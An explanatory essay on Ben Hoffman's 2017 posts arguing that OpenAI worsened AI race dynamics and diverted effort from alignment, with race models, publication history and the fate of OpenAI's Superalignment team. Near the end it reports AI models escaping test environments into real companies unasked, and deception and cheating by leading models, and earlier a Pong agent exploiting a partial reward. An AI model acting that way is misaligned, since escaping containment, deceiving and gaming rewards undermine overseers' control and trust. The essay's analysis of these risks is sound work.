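# Ben Hoffman's 2017 argument that OpenAI makes humanity less safe

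## What Hoffman argued in 2017

In April 2017, Benjamin Hoffman published *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* on his blog, Compass Rose. He argued that OpenAI, a laboratory whose founders wanted advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to benefit everyone, was making a catastrophe from such AI more likely. He published two more posts within three weeks, both prompted by a $30 million grant to OpenAI from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving.

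### OpenAI and DeepMind in early 2017

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Donors including Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services pledged a total of $1 billion. The figure came from Musk; Brockman and Altman had first aimed for $100 million, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI*. The founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the pledges in the next few years.

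Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the grant notice of the foundation that paid the $30 million, lists two aims for OpenAI, which are to build safe AI and to spread AI's benefits as widely and evenly as possible. It also says that most of OpenAI's work at the time went into advancing the state of the art. OpenAI published that work. In 2016 it released Gym, a toolkit for testing programs that learn by trial and reward, and Universe, a platform for training and measuring them on games, websites and other applications. Openness here means publishing research, code or models for anyone to use. It is separate from sharing AI's benefits, which a secretive laboratory could also do. OpenAI's leaders had not promised to stay open forever. In March 2016 Brockman and Musk agreed to tell *Wired* magazine that OpenAI was sharing all its research for now but might withhold dangerous technologies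 in the long term.

In their emails from around 2016, OpenAI's leaders treated DeepMind as their main competitor, according to Timelines Wiki. DeepMind was a London company owned by Google and run by Demis Hassabis, and in March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. DeepMind's expenses for 2017 were $442 million, while OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, a large part of its total spending. Early that year, OpenAI's leaders concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing, according to OpenAI (2024), the company's history of its dispute with Musk. One reader of Hoffman's post pointed out that Google Brain and the AI groups at Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were all older than OpenAI.

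### The ideas behind the argument

Hoffman wrote for people who already worried about superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task. They feared that someone would learn to build such a system before anyone had learned to make it pursue what people intend. Making an AI pursue what people intend is the problem of alignment, which Hoffman also calls "value alignment" or "AI safety". Capability research (he writes "capacity research") makes AI systems more powerful, whatever they pursue. Which of the two is finished first matters most in a fast takeoff, when an AI improves itself too quickly for people to correct their mistakes. Engineers would then have only one attempt, whereas with gradual progress they could find a fault in one system and repair it in the next.

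Hoffman had worked for GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. In the comments on *Ben Hoffman's donor recommendations* (Bensinger, 2018), he describes his former employer as GiveWell and Open Philanthropy together. Both organizations belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Hoffman had also shared a house with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and became the main person to respond to Hoffman's argument. Christiano now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, as Wilkins (2026) notes in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*.

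### The argument of the first post

The earliest comments on the first post date from 3 April 2017, a few days after Vipul Naik and others began discussing the grant in public. Hoffman's reasoning has the following steps.

1. People can do something now about the risks of superintelligent AI. (Hoffman states this as a condition and does not argue for it.)
2. Nobody knows which research will lead to superintelligence. The work of OpenAI and DeepMind may bear directly on it, or it may largely not.
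3. Suppose that it does. Alignment is hard and capability is probably easier, so a team in a hurry is likely to have a powerful system before it has a safe one.
4. As a credible rival, OpenAI deprives DeepMind of the comfortable lead that would have let it stop and check its work. Both now have a reason to hurry.
5. OpenAI's published results help other developers to catch up, and some of them may care less about safety.
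6. Suppose instead that the work largely does not lead to superintelligence. OpenAI still presents it as a way to safe superintelligence, and so draws money, time and talent away from alignment.
7. Either way, OpenAI makes humanity less safe.

The opening condition mostly determines who the argument is for. If nothing anyone does now can affect the outcome, OpenAI cannot have made it worse, and the people it drew away from alignment could have done nothing useful there. A reader who thinks superintelligence is impossible, or centuries away, will find no case against OpenAI here. But Hoffman wanted to reach the donors who were funding alignment research in 2017, and they had already accepted the condition.

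Hoffman argued that developers can cut safety work for fear that a rival will finish first, even when they are all acting out of concern for the world. One team worries that the other will release something dangerous, so it skips some safety steps to finish first. The other team, which trusts itself more than its rival, notices the rush, gets scared, and rushes out a system it believes is probably safe. The result is less safety checking than either team would have done alone.

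Hoffman cited two earlier critics on the danger of publication. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander had argued that OpenAI's model makes most sense if AI advances slowly and stays easy to control, and had asked what would happen if it did neither. Hoffman also cited the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* on the harm that could come from openly sharing a technology with extreme destructive potential.

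Hoffman argued that if the laboratories' work did not lead to superintelligence, the harm would be less dramatic. He expected small research groups that studied the long-run problem directly, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, to find it harder to raise money. He noted that the OpenAI grant exceeded Open Philanthropy's recent grants to MIRI, FHI and two similar organisations combined. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would also have less time for other work because he would be serving on OpenAI's board. And newcomers who wanted to work on AI safety would first encounter an organisation devoted mainly to capability research, because OpenAI would dominate the field's public image.

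### What he granted

Hoffman thought this second possibility, in which the work does not lead to superintelligence, was more likely than an arms race, though less terrible. Readers lost sight of this almost at once. Andrew Schreiber, commenting on the day of the earliest replies, summarized the hypothesis as a claim that OpenAI was fuelling an arms race.

Hoffman also did not oppose openness in itself. He wrote that as long as OpenAI's research was not dangerously close to superintelligence, sharing it was better than not sharing it, and could be a "fantastic public good". He repeated the point to Christiano in the comments, adding that such work did not need to be called "AI safety". Later that month, in *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*, he wrote that openness makes sense for weak AI, but that the builders of truly strong AI should cooperate in a single closed effort. He thought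 it more likely that OpenAI's research was not dangerously close to superintelligence, in which case publishing it did good and the harm came from calling it "AI safety".

Hoffman was much less confident than the post's title suggests. He said that even well-informed people should be very uncertain about AI, and that he would not be surprised if his opinion changed a lot after posting. He published because he thought that this process of changing his mind should happen in public.

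### Whether two cases are enough

Although research either bears on superintelligence or does not, Hoffman's wording leaves room for a third case. He first considers work that is "directly relevant", then laboratories that are "largely not" working on highly relevant problems. Much research plausibly falls in between, such as a training method that a later superintelligence would use, but only after many other discoveries. Such work would cause a little hurry and a little distraction, so its existence does not by itself clear OpenAI. But Hoffman would have to show that these small harms outweigh any gain in safety, and in both cases he lists only harms. Leaving out the gains may be fair when the harms are large, but a modest gain could outweigh slight harms.

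Hoffman says that a race is dangerous mainly in a fast takeoff, and that with smooth progress there may be plenty of time to correct errors. He does not separately assess the case where OpenAI's work leads to superintelligence gradually, but on his premises the race would do much less harm in that case.

A laboratory might also do both kinds of research well. Christiano's programme, prosaic alignment, aims to align AI built with existing machine-learning methods, without waiting for new theory. If that can work, a laboratory at the front of machine learning is a sensible place to do it, and the same research can be relevant both to superintelligence and to its safety. Hoffman replied that he thought MIRI's view was more likely than not to be right: human-level AI will differ in kind from present systems and need a different kind of safety work. Another commenter, Jeffrey Ladish, argued that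 machine-learning researchers would listen to safety arguments from people who had made real advances in the field, but not from MIRI or FHI. Hoffman answered a similar suggestion by saying that hearing the right words from a prestigious laboratory was not enough, and that some of the listeners would have to do the research.

In the post, Hoffman had already conceded most of the premises of this objection. He thought OpenAI's capability research was good and its safety researchers were sincere, and he named Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, as one of the most careful thinkers he knew. He wrote only that he did not see how capability and safety research made sense jointly in the same organisation. He did not explain why the harm from the first must exceed the good from the second, which is arguably the weakest part of his argument. The facts at the time supported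 him better than his reasoning did, since Christiano agreed that OpenAI was not then investing much in alignment.

### The puzzle, and the two later posts

Hoffman closed by asking how good people trying to spend money on an important problem had ended up funding the thing most likely to make it worse, a question he could not answer. He said he had talked to many people in the AI-risk community, and that they had often tried to build the best case for OpenAI, but none would claim as their own opinion that OpenAI "as conceived" was a good idea.

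This is hearsay from Hoffman's acquaintances, and it concerns OpenAI's original conception, which was not quite what OpenAI was doing by 2017. The first commenter on Hoffman's post made that point, writing that safety-minded staff had helped reduce openness to a background value that OpenAI would respect only as long as it was safe. Hoffman preferred to take the public promises at face value. He thought something was going badly wrong if an organisation could promise to do what experts thought harmful and receive few public complaints. People did defend OpenAI after the post appeared, though mostly as it then stood. Schreiber, who believed that a race had begun with or without OpenAI, called OpenAI "a massive boon" for safety.

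In the two later posts Hoffman turned from the laboratory to its funder. Open Philanthropy (2017) had announced $10 million a year for three years and a board seat for Karnofsky, and some observers thought the seat cheap at 3 per cent of OpenAI's pledged endowment. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017), which had comments by 19 April, argued instead that a sum that small could hardly matter to OpenAI, so OpenAI must have been getting something else from the deal. The obvious candidate was endorsement by a respected funder of AI safety. The first post had treated the grant as a diversion of money and of Karnofsky's time. This one added the objection that the grant gave OpenAI legitimacy as a serious safety organisation.

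*Effective Altruism is self-recommending*, whose first comments date from 21 April, is much longer and mostly about charity. In it Hoffman offers something like an answer to his puzzle. GiveWell, he argues, won trust by predicting how much good charities would do, but as far as he could tell nobody had gone back to test the predictions. It measured its own success by the attention it received and the money it moved. GiveWell had expected VillageReach, a health charity and an early favourite, to save a life for every $1,000. It later doubted that conclusion, but its impact page still counted the donations. Hoffman argues that this kind of credit let the same people move from choosing among existing charities to designing new programmes, and then to buying a say in how OpenAI was run. He calls the pattern a moral confidence game, in which people treat past promises and past trust as a track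 record that justifies more trust.

Hoffman's judgement of the grant itself was milder than his accusation. He agreed with Open Philanthropy about the risks of superintelligence and saw narrow reasons to expect some improvement at OpenAI, though he thought it would be small and ill-defined and might also make the laboratory look more legitimate than it was. He acknowledged that insiders might know things that were hard to explain to outsiders. He asked outsiders to wait for results before entrusting Open Philanthropy with anything more.

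## Whether another lab and open research made a race more likely

Hoffman argues that if OpenAI's work does lead to superintelligence, it makes humanity less safe in two ways. He claims that a strong second laboratory makes the leader hurry, and that open results help more rivals to appear. Either claim could be true without the other. A secretive competitor would still have put pressure on DeepMind, and DeepMind could have created rivals by publishing its own work even if OpenAI had never existed.

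### From a comfortable lead to skipped safety work

A lab a year ahead of its rivals can spend six months checking a dangerous system and still finish first. Hoffman thought OpenAI had taken this kind of lead away from DeepMind.

Hoffman's argument assumes that DeepMind was willing to use its spare time for safety, but he showed only that it could have. He added that a race makes DeepMind more dangerous, however dangerous it was before. That is plausible, but if DeepMind would have rushed anyway, OpenAI took away little time that would have gone to safety.

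Hoffman did not cite a formal model of such a race, though one existed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care whose AI works, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

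Suppose μ = 1, e = 1 and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety level by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by a point. A win is worth s, so the team gains 0.01 × s. It also adds a point of disaster risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.01 × 1/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at s = 1/n. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being careless. The chance of disaster is therefore 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five.

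The general result for uninformed teams is s = μ/(en), with total safety whenever μ is at least en. Armstrong and colleagues also analyze the cases where each team knows its own capability and where every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| What teams know | Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
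| Everybody's capability | 1 | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Nobody's capability | 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 0.5 | 5 | 3% | 1.3% |

The second row is closest to Hoffman's story. When every team can see how the others are doing, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e. Adding teams shrinks the average lead and so reduces safety.

The last two rows show when extra teams do not add danger. If enmity is low enough, no team thinks beating a rival is worth the risk. If capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own strength, only weak teams take risks, and having more teams makes a weak winner less likely.

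The model shows that Hoffman's reasoning is coherent, but it cannot show that real laboratories behave this way, because it assumes that caution slows development. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all weaken the link between competition and danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the link. Participants in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind led them to choose unsafe development more often. This result fits a challenger such as OpenAI better than a leader such as DeepMind.

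A recent economic model is consistent with Hoffman's argument about the direction of the effect, since adding laboratories makes each one race harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months. A common rule on how much computing power goes into research would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a published scenario, where they are judgements, so the results illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast.

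### How much one more laboratory adds

In the first row of the table, adding a second team raises the risk the most, from zero to 50 per cent, because a team on its own has no reason to skimp. Adding a sixth team raises it only from 80 to 83 per cent. Hoffman wrote as if OpenAI were the second serious laboratory. One of his readers insisted that Google Brain and the three other older groups counted too, which would make OpenAI more like the sixth.

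Hoffman conceded that this might be right. He replied that perhaps DeepMind was not an especially big deal and Hassabis was just good at self-promotion, though Open Philanthropy also seemed to think DeepMind was the only other serious player. He told Christiano that if OpenAI was not going to be a standout with very few rivals, its main effect was "eating up unjustified buzz". In a crowded field, the complaint about a race applies to AI laboratories in general, and the remaining complaint about OpenAI in particular is that it distracts people from alignment.

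Other readers argued that DeepMind had done more than OpenAI to start a race. Schreiber thought OpenAI's part was "massively dwarfed" by that of DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had beaten Lee Sedol and then won all 60 of its games against other professionals. He expected the Chinese, Japanese and Korean governments to respond with supercomputers and money. Another commenter said that AlphaGo had directly prompted Korean investment in AI. Hoffman replied to that commenter on a different point and did not address AlphaGo. The example was awkward for him because he wanted to protect DeepMind's caution, yet DeepMind had produced the most provocative result in the field.

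There were also signs of a race before OpenAI had published anything. In December 2015, days after OpenAI's launch, Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that people in the field had given him the impression of growing competition. He wondered whether OpenAI was an act of desperation by people who saw no other way to keep pace while staying careful.

Christiano agreed that N + 1 groups are generally harder to coordinate than N, though he thought Hoffman had significantly overstated the effect. But he argued that groups that want a good outcome and can make credible promises to each other can coordinate as closely as they like, so he found it nearly as plausible that one more well-intentioned group would help as that it would hurt. In the terms of the model, Christiano expected the new team to reduce enmity, and at e = 0.2 even five teams take full precautions. He also asked Hoffman whether,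 if he were Musk and expected Google and DeepMind to do something destructive, he would really leave them to it because an extra player makes things worse, all else equal.

The founders had considered much the same question. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. This email came out in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, as did one from September 2017 in which Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship" (artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do anything a human can). Because they feared a rival that much, the founders were not well placed to reduce enmity.

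OpenAI did make one promise of the kind Christiano had in mind. In its 2018 charter, it committed to stop competing with any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to AGI first, and to start assisting that project. But the charter leaves the terms to be settled case by case, so a rival could hardly rely on it enough to slow down.

### Publication, monopoly and an ambiguous promise

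On Slate Star Codex, Alexander had described AI development as a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first and is faster because he skips the tests. Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join his team and discover things that Dr. Amoral doesn't know. If Dr. Good publishes those discoveries, Dr. Amoral can use them at once, and the most careless person in the world determines how fast AI is developed.

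Bostrom raised a similar worry more cautiously in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the developers, so more of them end up close to the front. Suppose a method of control takes six months to install after the rest of the AI works. In a close race, a team that spends those six months may lose the lead to someone less careful. The same applies if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Bostrom also expected safety research to be fairly open anyway, so more openness would mostly speed up other AI work. But he thought that sharing safety methods and goals was plausibly good, and that publishing a little more basic research would probably do good in the near term.

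In 2015 Musk and Altman argued for openness on the grounds that many AIs, controlled by many people, would keep a bad one in check, whereas nothing could counteract a single dominant AI that went wrong or fell into the wrong hands. Many people shared their worry about concentrated power, and Krakovna (2016) called it justified in *Clopen AI*. Bostrom agreed that openness makes a small group less likely to gain control of the future, but he doubted that having many AIs would keep them in check, since systems built from the same published code might all share the same flaw.

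Alexander thought the founders had their priorities wrong. He argued that governments know how to restrain monopolies, and that even rule by one company would be far better than extinction. The disagreement depends on whether people will be able to control the first very powerful AIs. If so, it matters a great deal who owns them, and openness is a reasonable safeguard. Otherwise, spreading the technology only increases the number of people who can cause the disaster.

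Christiano thought both sides overstated the importance of what OpenAI was then publishing. He believed a monopoly on AI had always been unlikely, and he expected access to computing hardware and researchers, rather than to 2017 results, to decide who could compete in future. He also thought competitors who were really open with one another might cooperate more. But he agreed that an unconditional commitment to publish everything could become a problem.

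Gan's model supports the point about cooperation only in an extreme case. If every laboratory published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Real releases are late and incomplete, and they also reach foreign rivals. OpenAI faced these limits in 2017. It could help other developers catch up but could not remove their reasons for wanting to win.

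The first commenter on Hoffman's post thought OpenAI was open in name only and said he was attacking a policy it did not have. Another made the same objection, pointing out that Sutskever and Brockman had both said they would not release dangerous work, and that DeepMind was about as open in practice. Hoffman replied that this looked more like "strategic ambiguity" than nuance. He suggested that OpenAI might simply be a bid for the "Good Guys AI" brand, and that outsiders should distrust all its specific promises because they contradicted one another. He gave hints from insiders little weight compared with institutional incentives and public commitments.

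### What OpenAI and its rivals did

A private email gives some support to both sides of that exchange. In January 2016 someone forwarded Alexander's essay to Musk, and Sutskever answered its argument. He accepted that open-sourcing everything could help an unscrupulous developer build an unsafe AI in a fast takeoff. He wrote that OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still right for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the emails in 2024, and the programmer Simon Willison reproduced the key passage on his blog.

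The insiders had therefore described the plan correctly. But less than a month before the email, Altman had told an interviewer, in a passage Slate Star Codex quoted, that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Hoffman was right that the public promise was unreliable, though OpenAI would break it by sharing less, as he wanted.

OpenAI became less open in stages. In February 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes text, for fear of misuse, then released it that November. In 2020 it described GPT-3 in a paper but kept the model's weights (the numbers that a trained model runs on) and sold access. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training data, citing competition as well as safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing will promote secrecy, and at OpenAI it did. OpenAI has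 since released some models openly, including two in August 2025, but Hoffman's warning about publication fits its first few years much better than the later ones.

In June 2017, Google researchers published the year's most important paper, which described the transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and nearly every large language model since. This is strong evidence that open research creates rivals, and it counts against Christiano's guess that access to 2017 results would matter little. But in this case Google was the leader and OpenAI was the rival it helped. OpenAI's own most influential publications were probably its 2020 papers showing that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power, so anyone with enough money then knew what to spend it on. Several Chinese companies now release model weights for anyone to download, and the best of these models trail the best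 closed ones by months.

Christiano was right about computing power, which was so expensive that OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 and billions more later. Before Microsoft invested, OpenAI was hardly the close competitor Hoffman had described. In December 2018 Musk told its leaders that he saw zero chance of it being relevant next to Google and DeepMind without a dramatic change in execution and resources.

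When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, but had kept it from general release, partly out of concern for its reputation. Within weeks Google's management had declared a "code red", and in February 2023 the company announced its own chatbot. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. In April Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind. This is the best evidence for Hoffman's claim about rivalry, because a competitor hurried a leader that had been taking its time. But Google was rushing out a chatbot, and the episode cannot show that it would also skip checks on a system it thought might kill people.

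OpenAI also produced rivals when its staff left, which Hoffman did not discuss. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. They took what they knew with them, and no policy on publishing papers would have prevented that. Bostrom had already identified staff movement as an important way for ideas to spread.

Anthropic is also a fair test of Christiano's hope, since its founders meant it to be an unusually careful laboratory. In February 2026 it dropped a promise to hold back its own models whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that such commitments made little sense for one company if competitors were "blazing ahead". OpenAI had made a similar allowance in its safety framework in April 2025. The framework now lets OpenAI adjust its requirements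 if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI must first announce the change and judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. Both laboratories give competition as a reason for promising less, which supports the claim about rivalry more directly than any evidence available in 2017, though a weaker promise does not prove that a company has done less safety work.

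AI companies have also coordinated to some extent. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. In Gan's model it does not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from going faster.

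Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has not settled these questions. He accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission, but in May 2026 a jury rejected his claims because he had filed them too late. The jurors did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. OpenAI's lawyers said it had needed to restructure to compete in the expensive race against Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), which would mean that the race had changed OpenAI as well as its rivals.

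### Where the researchers would have gone

None of these events shows what would have happened without OpenAI. Hoffman touched on this difficulty in a footnote to a comment, writing that OpenAI's researchers "would presumably just be doing AI research somewhere else". When people worried about AI took up the question again in 2020, they found that the answer depended on whether OpenAI's staff would otherwise have left the field, joined another laboratory, or worked in the same organisation with a different mission. The person who raised the question settled on comparing the real world with one in which OpenAI does not exist but its researchers do.

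In that world many of them would probably have worked at Google. Sutskever had come from Google Brain, and another prominent researcher had gone back there a few months before Hoffman's post. Google was already ahead, and much the same research might then have happened there. Its lead would have been longer, which is what Hoffman wanted, provided that Google used the time well.

But Musk and Altman wanted an alternative to Google, and Microsoft had billions to spend on one. Without OpenAI, they might have hired the same people under another name. OpenAI's effect on the race depends on how late that substitute would have arrived. OpenAI bet heavily on large language models and released one to the public while Google was still withholding its own. It brought the race forward by five years if nobody else would have done that for another five years, but by only a few months if Facebook or a start-up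 would have done it by the following summer.

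## Whether OpenAI drew effort away from alignment

Hoffman thought OpenAI's research would probably not lead to superintelligence. In that case, he argued, OpenAI draws money, attention and recruits away from alignment. He told Christiano that excitement about OpenAI would slow both AI and AI safety, but would slow safety more, because not every AI laboratory presented itself as a safety organisation.

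Hoffman wanted to protect groups such as MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. Its researchers mostly studied the mathematics of reasoning and decision-making, because they wanted guarantees that would hold for an AI of any strength. Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 for philosophers and scientists who studied threats to humanity's long-term future, including AI.

### The dispute over prosaic alignment

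In November 2016 Christiano had argued that people might build human-level AI with existing methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and he put the chance above 10 per cent. Developers would probably train such a system by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. But someone has to define the reward, and nobody knew how to write down what people want. Christiano thought that researchers could start on this problem at once, and that their work would matter most if human-level AI came soon. Even failure would teach them something, because if AI built this way cannot be aligned, nobody can catch up on safety after building it, and developers will have to agree to hold back.

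Christiano said that Hoffman had not really engaged with this argument. Hoffman agreed that he owed a response and gave a short one a few lines later. He thought MIRI was more likely than not right, in which case "people will work on the easier problem and call it the harder one". If prosaic alignment were enough, AI safety would not need to be a separate field, because it would be part of capability research. Christiano asked why that would be true. Hoffman did not reply to the question and gave no fuller answer in that discussion.

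Another commenter, Sarah Constantin, made the most detailed case against Christiano's research. She saw nothing wrong with starting on an easy problem, but she feared that OpenAI, as the biggest and most visible safety organisation, would convince technical people that the easy problem was the whole problem. They had a motive to believe this, because if AI safety was much like machine learning, researchers could move between the two fields without hurting their careers. Constantin expected the real problem to need entirely new fields of mathematics or computer science.

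Christiano replied that she had MIRI's view wrong. MIRI thought the problem he was working on was impossible, whereas he gave his approach about an even chance of success. He wanted researchers to try the easy approaches thoroughly before they united behind a very hard one, but MIRI believed it had already ruled the easy ones out. Zvi Mowshowitz, who leaned towards MIRI, thought Christiano's approach was far easier than MIRI's but probably impossible. He doubted that anyone could control even human beings through feedback without making them much less useful.

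The correction makes the charge against OpenAI more serious. On Constantin's account, OpenAI's alignment research would be useful but incomplete, whereas if MIRI was right, it might produce little except false confidence. But the two camps did overlap. At MIRI, Taylor and colleagues (2016) had studied how to align advanced machine-learning systems, such as how to get one to plan a search for a Parkinson's cure without drastic side effects.

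### Learning from human preferences

Two months after Hoffman's post, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for part of the problem Christiano had described, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The method trains programs to do things that people can recognise but cannot easily define. A person watches two clips of a program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second program, the reward predictor, learns from these choices to score behaviour, and the first program practises to raise its score. The person keeps judging new clips as the behaviour changes.

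If two clips have total scores A and B, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B)). Equal scores give 50 per cent, a one-point lead gives 73 per cent, and a three-point lead gives 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the person's choices as closely as possible.

People judged less than 1 per cent of what the programs did. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, although it never saw the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were uneven, even with 5,500 comparisons. Human feedback beat ordinary reinforcement learning in a driving game but did not get the program past the first level of Q*bert. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers did not know how to write a reward for backflips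 by hand.

One of their tests produced a small alignment failure. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept the ball in play endlessly. The predictor had captured only part of what the game rewards, and the program maximised that part.

The method was later used for much more than Atari games. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) made it the basis of a long-term research plan, in which AI systems would help people judge work too complex for them to check alone. OpenAI used human preferences to train language models to summarise text in 2020 and to follow instructions in 2022. People preferred one such model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI then used the method for ChatGPT, and the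 major laboratories all train their chat models on human or AI preferences in some form.

This is the best evidence that alignment research belonged at OpenAI, and also the best evidence for Hoffman's remark that successful prosaic alignment would be part of capability research. The method turned language models into a product, which led Google to move faster. Christiano argued in 2023 that the work had still done more good than harm, because companies would soon have found something similar anyway and researchers needed the simple method before they could study harder problems.

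### The charge after deep learning succeeded

Hoffman's second case required the methods of OpenAI and DeepMind to stop producing progress long before superintelligence, which has not happened. The most capable AI systems of 2026 all use deep learning, the many-layered neural networks that both laboratories were working on in 2017. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) says that the leading companies are now racing to build systems that improve themselves. The outcome was the case Hoffman thought less likely, and his distraction argument, taken literally, no longer applies.

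But deep learning's success does not show that anyone can align a superintelligence built with it, so the argument can be restated. A company has a commercial reason to make its models follow instructions, and would pay for that research even if it cared nothing about extinction. It has much less reason to pay for research on controlling a system whose work its staff can no longer check, because customers do not need that yet. OpenAI could still be a distraction if its reputation for safety draws researchers to work on following instructions while they and everyone else believe they are solving the problem of control.

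OpenAI distinguished between the two problems in July 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had come from DeepMind. It wrote that learning from human feedback depends on people's ability to supervise an AI and would not scale to superintelligence. It gave the team four years to solve the problem and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Because the promise didn't cover computing power acquired later, that share would be less than a thousandth of OpenAI's total in 2027 if the total grew fourfold a year.

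The team did work on the harder problem. In one experiment it used a model at about the level of GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. On language tasks GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor but below its own best. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI broke up the team after less than a year. Leike said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that OpenAI had never delivered the 20 per cent.

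This supports the restated charge better than anything Hoffman could have cited in 2017. A safety-minded group inside OpenAI identified the neglected problem, got a public promise of resources, and then lost out to product development. Defenders can answer that no outside group could have run the experiment in 2023, since only OpenAI had full access to GPT-4.

Researchers at Anthropic, which also trains its models on preferences, do not think this kind of training has solved the harder problem. One of them wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models are "pretty well aligned". But according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was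 not clearly on track to get one. His colleague Samuel Marks said researchers had only methods that "nudge" AIs towards better behaviour. He pointed to models from several developers that had recently hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies without being asked to.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, chaired by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, describes early signs of deception and cheating in some leading models. Transformer's *The ball is in policymakers' hands* (2026) reports that safeguards are not keeping up. So the training works in most ordinary use but sometimes fails badly in unfamiliar situations. This fits Constantin's fear that defences against weak AI would not hold against strong AI, but it does not establish MIRI's claim that the approach cannot work.

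### Money and recruits

Hoffman was mostly wrong that OpenAI drew money away from alignment. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016, and it gave MIRI another $3.75 million later in 2017 and $7.7 million in 2020. In 2018 it promised FHI about £13 million. Good Ventures was not trying to spend its fortune quickly, so its grant to OpenAI left plenty of money for other groups.

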